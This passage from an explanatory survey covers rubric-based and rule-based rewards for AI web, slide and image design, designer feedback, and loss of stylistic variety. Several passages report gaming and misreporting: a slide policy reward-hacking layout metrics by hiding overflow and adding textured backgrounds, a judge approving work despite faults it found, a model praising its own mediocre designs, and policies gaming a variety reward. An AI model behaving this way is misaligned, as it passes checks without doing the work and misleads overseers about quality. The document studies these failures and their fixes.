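| Rubric judge | 84.4 | 82.8 to 85.8 | 85.7 | 75.5 |
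| Rules and rubric judge | 90.0 | 88.5 to 91.3 | 90.4 | 87.3 |

The rules raised the designers' ratings by 5.7 points and the rubric judge raised them by 2.8. Together they added 8.4, almost the sum of the separate gains. The rubric therefore improved the designs in ways that the rules did not, but the rules accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Training on the judge alone may have harmed advertisements with several product images. The designers' rating fell by 2.7 points, while the judge's score rose from 40 to 41 out of 50. Xu and colleagues note that a judge that scores the whole image can miss local faults, such as overlapping products or a missing one. The gate catches only some of these faults, because it rejects an advertisement only if at least two products are missing. There were only 160 requests of this kind, so the fall in the designers' rating could be due to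 chance.

The designers scored each advertisement on the same items as the reward, with half of the weight on the rules and half on the judge's six criteria. Their ratings show that they saw improvements in the qualities that the reward targeted, but a designer asked simply to pick a favourite might weigh those qualities differently. This scoring also favours the version trained on both the rules and the judge.

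The five designers' average rating had a reliability of 0.81. A single designer's rating would have a reliability of about 0.46, by the formula that *RAR²* uses for repeated verdicts. Averaging the five ratings made it possible to detect differences of a few points between methods.

The correlation between the automatic scores and the designers' ratings was 0.61 when the researchers pooled all eight models' advertisements, but typically 0.39 within a single model. The lower figure is more relevant to GRPO, which compares outputs from the same model.

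### Can rules improve designs without a rubric?

Training on rules alone can also produce slides that people prefer. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on four layout measurements: the slide's proportions, empty space, colliding elements and visual balance. The share of slides with acceptable proportions rose from 36% to 85%, and collisions fell by 43%. People's average rating of overall quality rose from 3.31 to 3.56. The model also did better than one trained on an AI model's scores.

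The measurements detected these faults more accurately than AI judges did. Given one slide that human annotators had marked as having too much empty space and one that they had not, the program gave the flawed slide the worse score 89% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2. For incorrect proportions, the figures were 77% and 56%.

Fixed rules did not prevent reward hacking. The policy learned to force a slide into the right shape by hiding whatever didn't fit, and to add textured backgrounds so that the program no longer measured empty areas as empty. Penalties for these tricks made the policy abandon error-prone layouts and produce less varied slides. Pan and colleagues instead removed the code that hid the overflow before measuring a slide's shape, and removed background images and blurred fine texture before measuring empty space.

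### The same rubric can work well or badly

How the judge applies a rubric also affects whether the reward follows people's preferences. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) describes a model that rewrites requests for an image generator. The researchers compared two rewards based on the same design rubric: one where the judge scored each image separately, and one where it saw all the images for a request together and scored them as a group.

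Blinded human raters compared pairs of images that the policy had produced during training. Scores from judging each image separately matched the raters' preferences on 50.9% of pairs, about the same as guessing, while scores from judging a group of images side by side matched on 59.1%. Training with the group scores raised the model's benchmark result by 0.65 points, and training with the separate scores lowered it by 0.16. These results support judging images side by side, but they don't show whether people preferred the trained model's images to the original model's.

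A gain of a few points on a rubric can also mean a large improvement in preference or none. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao et al., 2026), professional designers compared work by 11 models in Figma, a design program, without knowing which model had made it. Three AI judges scored the same models' work on 22 criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.7% on the rubric and won 78.0% of its comparisons, while GPT-6 Astra scored 85.7% and won 68.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 3.5 points more than Qwen 3.8 Max on the rubric but won slightly fewer comparisons (46.8% against 48.8%). Rubric scores were still informative, matching the designers' choice in 76.6% of individual comparisons.

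### Learning from designers' comments, sketches and edits

Another approach is to train on designers' work directly, without asking an AI judge to apply written criteria. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, recruited 21 designers at a large technology company, with 2 to more than 30 years of experience. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four kinds of feedback:

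- choosing the better of two screens
- writing comments on a screen
- sketching boxes or points on a screen and attaching comments to them
- editing the screen in a design program

The researchers turned this feedback into training pairs, each with a better and a worse screen. The rankings already had this form. For comments and sketches, a language model revised the page's code to follow the designer's advice, and the revised screen counted as better than the original. For direct edits, the designer's edited version counted as better.

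Six of the researchers then looked at a sample of the pairs without knowing which screen was supposed to be better. The table shows how often they chose that screen.

| Feedback | Examples collected | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% |

Rankings were by far the fastest to collect, but the researchers agreed with them no more often than chance. The screens came from the eight that an automatic scorer rated highest out of 32 attempts at each request, so few had obvious faults. Pairs made from edits are easier to judge because one screen is a deliberate improvement on the other. Edits also show what to change, such as moving the booking button if the clinic page hides it. A ranking would only record which of two flawed pages someone preferred.

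The researchers used each kind of feedback to tune a small reward model that scores screenshots. Each reward model then scored a large set of generated pages, and the researchers trained the page-writing model to prefer the highest-scoring page for each request over a randomly chosen one. They did not use a rubric or GRPO.

The same six researchers made 405 blind comparisons between six models: the original, one trained with a reward model that had no designer feedback, and one for each kind of feedback. The model trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on direct edits also beat the original. Comments and rankings brought no improvement, and the model trained on rankings came last, although it had the most data. Each pair of models had only about 27 comparisons, so the margin of error is up to 19 percentage points and small differences in the order are uncertain.

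In a second study, the reward model trained on sketches improved two other page-writing models. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, then produced screens that the researchers preferred to GPT-5's. The 21 designers spent less than four hours in total on the sketches, though the reward model also learned from pairs that an existing scorer labelled.

These results cover only appearance, because the raters saw a single screenshot of each page. The raters were also members of the research team rather than independent designers. Wu and colleagues' study shows that a small amount of specific feedback can improve a model's designs, but they did not train a version of the model on a rubric reward, so we can't conclude that this feedback works better than a rubric.

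## Do rubric rewards push designs towards one style?

Training could leave the policy with a single style even if the judge scores every page fairly. Suppose dental clinic pages with the cartoon hippo score 0.80 on average and pages with quiet photographs score 0.78. Both scores are reasonable, and a clinic might want either page. But a policy that maximises its expected reward should produce the hippo page every time, because photograph pages score 0.02 lower on average.

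GRPO strengthens this pull because it magnifies small gaps. In a group with two pages of each kind, the hippo pages get an advantage of 1 and the photograph pages get −1. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy works the other way. For a policy trained on the raw rewards, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives:

final odds = starting odds × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty strength)

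If the two styles start out equally likely, a penalty strength of 0.1 leaves 1.2 hippo pages for every photograph page, and a strength of 0.01 leaves 7.4.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) explains theoretically how training on a single score, including with GRPO, erodes variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) shows the effect in database queries. The researchers built a model that answered in five styles, trained it with GRPO and the usual penalty, and then sampled 32 answers to each question. After training, most answers were in one style. Forward KL, a different form of the penalty, preserved much more of the variety.

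The rubric's content also affects how similar designs become. If the same rubric rewards one dominant button on every page, the clinic's site and a law firm's site will both move towards that layout. The rubric gives no credit for an unusual composition unless a criterion covers it.

### Anthropic's four criteria

In March 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the wording of the criteria seemed to shape the style of the designs. Without special instructions, its model Claude tended to produce safe, predictable layouts, and it praised its own mediocre work. The author therefore had one Claude agent build a page and another judge it on four criteria:

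- **Design quality:** the colours, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
- **Originality:** the page shows deliberate choices instead of templates, library defaults or signs of AI generation, such as purple gradients over white cards.
- **Craft:** the spacing, contrast, colour harmony and typographic hierarchy are sound.
- **Functionality:** users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks.

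The first two criteria carried more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The author calibrated the judge with scored examples that reflected the author's preferences. In each round, the judge operated the live page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the criteria and wrote a critique. The building agent then either refined the design or started again in a new direction. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

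The scores guided revision but did not change Claude's weights. The critique became part of the input for the next round.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the designs usually became more distinctive and complex. But the author regularly preferred a middle round to the last one. In one run, Claude designed a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, it had produced a polished, dark landing page, much as the author expected. In the tenth, it discarded that page and built a 3D room with a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries.

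The criteria also included phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality", which pushed the designs towards a particular look. Both agents had the criteria in their instructions, so the phrase could have influenced the builder directly. Even the first-round designs, made before any feedback, were better than Claude's work without the criteria. In training, a policy usually doesn't see the rubric, so the phrase would affect its style only through the judge's scores. The author reports no blind comparisons or tests of alternative wording, so the effect of "museum quality" is one person's observation.

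The same author then used a similar method to build whole applications. A planning agent expanded a short request into a specification, and the judge tested the running program. Each criterion had a minimum score, and a stage of the work failed if it fell below any of them. Building a tool for making video games this way cost over 20 times as much as using a single agent. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the other version was playable and had a consistent visual identity based on the planner's specification. The judge first needed several rounds of correction because it would find real faults and then justify approving the work anyway.

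### Does training reduce variety?

In the training experiment described in the previous section, Choubey and colleagues measured distinctiveness, which is how much a model's pages differ from one brief to another.

| Model | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Single-turn training | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Trained with the layered reward | 0.45 | 0.45 |

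On unfamiliar tasks, distinctiveness fell from 0.47 to 0.454 with the layered reward. The fall is small, and the rubric may not have caused it. Both trained models first learned from the same 48 example pages, which could also have made their work more alike. The untrained model reached 0.532 when a rewritten prompt asked for an explicit artistic direction. This larger rise suggests that the model could already produce more varied pages but seldom did so by default.

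The researchers blame the fall on a reward that left out the measures of generic design and the criterion for artistic direction. Without them, 80% of the reward for pages in a named style came from AI judges, which favoured their own "central taste". The rubric also had no criterion for whether a page followed the requested style.

Image generators show a much larger loss. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the image model FLUX after training on HPS-v2.1, a reward model built from people's choices between images. They prompted it for many artistic styles and measured style coverage, which is how much of that range appeared in the images.

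| Training method | HPS-v2.1 score | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.253 |

The two GRPO methods raised the score and narrowed the range of styles. They also produced nearly identical faces when the prompts called for different people. The reward model, HPS-v2.1, gives higher scores to smooth, glossy images, even when the prompt asks for minimalism. Chen and colleagues learned a correction for this bias, and training with it gave wider style coverage than the original model had. In this case, much of the narrowing came from the reward model's bias. The reward was a single preference score, so the result may not fully apply to rubrics.

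A reward without an AI judge can also push designs towards one style. When Pan and colleagues trained their slide model on layout rules alone and removed the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, it quickly converged on a highly templated design and stopped producing varied layouts, which were more prone to errors.

Reinforcement learning does not always remove much variety, though. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning on text tasks. Those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for correct code kept 88%. Models that went through full training were less diverse on average, so other stages probably contribute to the loss. In *GenPage* (2026), a model that assembles Netflix homepages chose more varied items as reinforcement learning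 progressed, although the reward did not include variety. That result concerns the mix of items on a page, not the page's visual style.

### How alike are AI-generated interfaces?

*Design Creativity Bench* compared designs from 15 current models with human designs for the same 160 briefs. The briefs came in pairs with the same goal but different subjects and content. An automatic measure scored how different two designs were, from 0 (identical) to 1.

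| Comparison | AI models | Human designs |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief, compared with other models' designs | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Same goal, different subject | 0.581 | 0.902 |

Every model met over 90% of the yes-or-no criteria for its briefs, and the human designs met 98%. A rubric that checks only whether a page fulfils its brief would therefore almost entirely miss how similar the models' designs are.

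GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other models (0.646) but changed least from one subject to another (0.472). The model has a recognisable style and tends to repeat it. Across the 15 models, the rankings on these two measures were unrelated.

The human figures probably overstate how varied one designer's work would be, because several designers took part and they adapted examples from public design libraries. The benchmark's creators also work for a company that sells AI design tools. The benchmark doesn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show whether rubric rewards caused the sameness.

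*Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz et al., 2026) compared 120 interfaces from five AI tools and reported that they converged in appearance and layout, while colours varied more. The evidence for convergence is weak. The average visual distance between two tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151, which shows that all pairs of tools were about equally different, but not that their designs were alike. The study also had no human designs for comparison. The paper cites earlier work that found websites had been growing more similar since 2007, largely because developers shared the same libraries, so AI tools did not start the trend.

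Repeated requests to one tool give clearer evidence. In *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked an interface agent at Google Labs five times for a meditation app's home screen. All five designs had pale sage-green colours, the same heading font and sunlit nature scenes.

### Rewarding originality or variety

An originality criterion is the simplest remedy, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it can move a model away from its default designs. But a judge that scores one page at a time can't detect whether the policy produces the same design for every request. If the criterion penalises purple gradients, the policy may switch to another fashionable look and repeat that instead. To detect this repetition, the judge would need to compare pages from several requests.

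Training can also reward attempts for differing from one another. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses an AI judge to group attempts by overall strategy, then gives correct answers with a rare strategy more weight in training. With six hippo pages and two photograph pages, weighting each page in inverse proportion to the size of its group would make a photograph page count three times as much as a hippo page. The paper developed the method for problems with correct answers, so a design version would need a quality threshold. Without one, the policy could earn extra reward for pages that are rare because they are bad.

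A policy can also game a reward for variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes models rewarded when an AI judge considered their mathematical approaches different. According to a second judge not used in training, all three versions of this reward produced less variety than training on quality alone. During training, variety fell by 18% according to the judge that supplied the reward and by 38% according to the second judge.

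Changing the training objective can preserve variety without having to define it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes FlowRL, which trains a policy to produce answers in proportion to their rewards instead of always seeking the highest-reward answer. With scores of 0.80 and 0.78, the hippo and the photographs would both remain common. If the judge unfairly gives the photographs 0.3, this method can't correct the score.

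### Choosing a style before grading

A rubric can instead grade a page against the style the user requested. For a calm clinic page with photographs, it would reward restraint and not require bright colours. Choubey and colleagues propose testing originality measures by whether they detect that a page follows its stated direction, rather than by how often they agree with experts.

Many users don't specify a style, so a program may have to choose one. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the agent proposes three themes (safe, refined and experimental), and a sampler picks one before the agent writes any code. On short requests, this lowered the average similarity between repeated screens from 0.677 to 0.544. An AI judge preferred the new screens slightly more often than the old ones (38.8% to 35.3%, with the rest mostly ties). The pages' structure changed much less than their colours and fonts.

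*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) chooses features for new designs from a collection of existing ones. For web pages, a model lists how the collected pages differ, and a program samples a combination of features for each new page. With this method, the estimated number of distinct designs among ten pages from GPT-5.5 rose from 2.4 to 4.1.

Simply asking for something different can lower quality. When Triaridis and colleagues told an agent to make each of 20 folding chairs unlike the previous ones, the chairs became more varied, but their average quality score from an AI agent fell from 82 to 71. With sampled features, the chairs were even more varied and scored 84.

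These methods add variety when the model generates a design, and they require no training. A developer could also use them during training by sampling a direction for each request and grading every attempt in the group against it. The hippo and the photographs would no longer compete for the same reward.

A further step would be to write rubrics for individual users. DesignPref found that one designer's taste can be learned, which suggests that this could work. But if a model writes the rubric, the criteria may reflect the model's own defaults. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models presenting a minimalist layout as a Japanese cultural preference, although Japanese web design often favours dense information. People from the intended audience would need to write or check such criteria.

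### When sameness is useful

Products often need a consistent style. The clinic's booking form should match its home page, and a new button should match the old ones. Choubey and colleagues trained their model on several tasks, including adding a component using only a given design system, and its average quality score on that task rose from 0.64 to 0.84. In *Generative UI* (2026), small changes to a model's instructions kept its pages, including their images and icons, in one chosen style.

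A reward for variety could work against this. Pan and colleagues considered one for slides but rejected it because it favoured slides that didn't follow the user's instructions or clashed with the preceding slides. However, consistency within one product doesn't require different products to look alike. If a model uses its own style for both the clinic and a law firm, neither gets a distinct identity.

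There is also little evidence so far that users benefit from more variety. Zhang and colleagues tested their method for 54 days in a live product, varying both themes and images. Users asked for corrections in 38.1% of conversations with the method and 37.9% without it, and they did not export more designs. Negative ratings were 14.6% lower with the method, but the difference could be due to chance. The method's extra step also made the product slightly slower and increased server errors. The researchers recommend more variety during early brainstorming and less once a brand is fixed. The clinic might therefore see both the hippo and the photographs at first, then use its choice on every later page.
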